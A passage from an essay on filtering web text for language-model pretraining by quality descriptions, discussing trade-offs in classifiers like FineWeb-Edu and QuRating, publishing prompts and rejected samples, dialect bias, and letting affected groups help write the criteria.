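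A short prompt doesn't show everything that affects what passes the filter, though. A single score also hides trade-offs, such as the one between expertise and common sense in QuRating's results, and a developer can't weigh losses that don't appear in the ratings.

Combining several criteria has raised benchmark scores by less than a point over the best single criterion, so a developer could reasonably choose between one and several on other grounds, such as which is easier to check. The evidence for controlling the mix of topics and formats is stronger. In *Organize the Web*, quotas for these added two points to FineWeb-Edu's average, though the researchers had tuned the quotas for two of the nine tests. A developer can combine the two approaches by publishing one readable description, using it to rank pages within each topic, and setting separately how much of each topic to keep.

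### Opening the standard to scrutiny

Several projects already publish their descriptions of quality. Wettig and colleagues released their prompts, model and rated text, and Idahl and colleagues released their full instructions. Website owners could tailor their pages to a published description, as they do for search engines. This is a real risk, since rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style already raises their educational scores. However, keeping the prompt secret gives little protection once the classifier is public.

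Rejected text would show a description's effects better than its wording does. Hugging Face has in effect released the text its educational filter rejected, because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public and anyone can look at what FineWeb-Edu leaves out. Researchers found the drop in African American Language by making that comparison. A company that won't release its whole collection could publish a sample, but a random one would reveal little about small groups. If a group wrote 0.03% of the rejected pages, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about three of them. The company would need to sample some topics, some dialects and pages near the threshold more heavily, and remove personal details and abuse before publishing.

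The people whose writing a filter judges could also help write the criteria. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) is a small step towards this because it draws its criteria from research on teaching and reading, though that is different from asking learners or teachers what they value. It rates factual accuracy, engagement and lesson structure separately, and treats a text's level as a description of its audience, not its quality. For beginning readers, its instructions favour familiar words and culturally familiar settings. In single training runs, models trained on mixtures chosen this way scored higher on average across nine benchmarks than a FineWeb-Edu baseline.

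A fuller version could start with pages near the threshold. Members of a group would read kept and rejected pages written by people like them, mark the decisions they disagreed with, and propose changes to the description. The developer would run the new wording on the same pages, check whether the disputed decisions changed, and measure what else the new wording let in. The developer could then train small models on the pages selected under the old and new wording and compare their performance.

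A group that wrote its own description would have to decide who speaks for it, and its members may disagree. Some may want their community's writing used in training, while others would rather keep theirs out. If nurses, rappers and florists each wrote a description, the developer would still have to decide how much text to take from each group.
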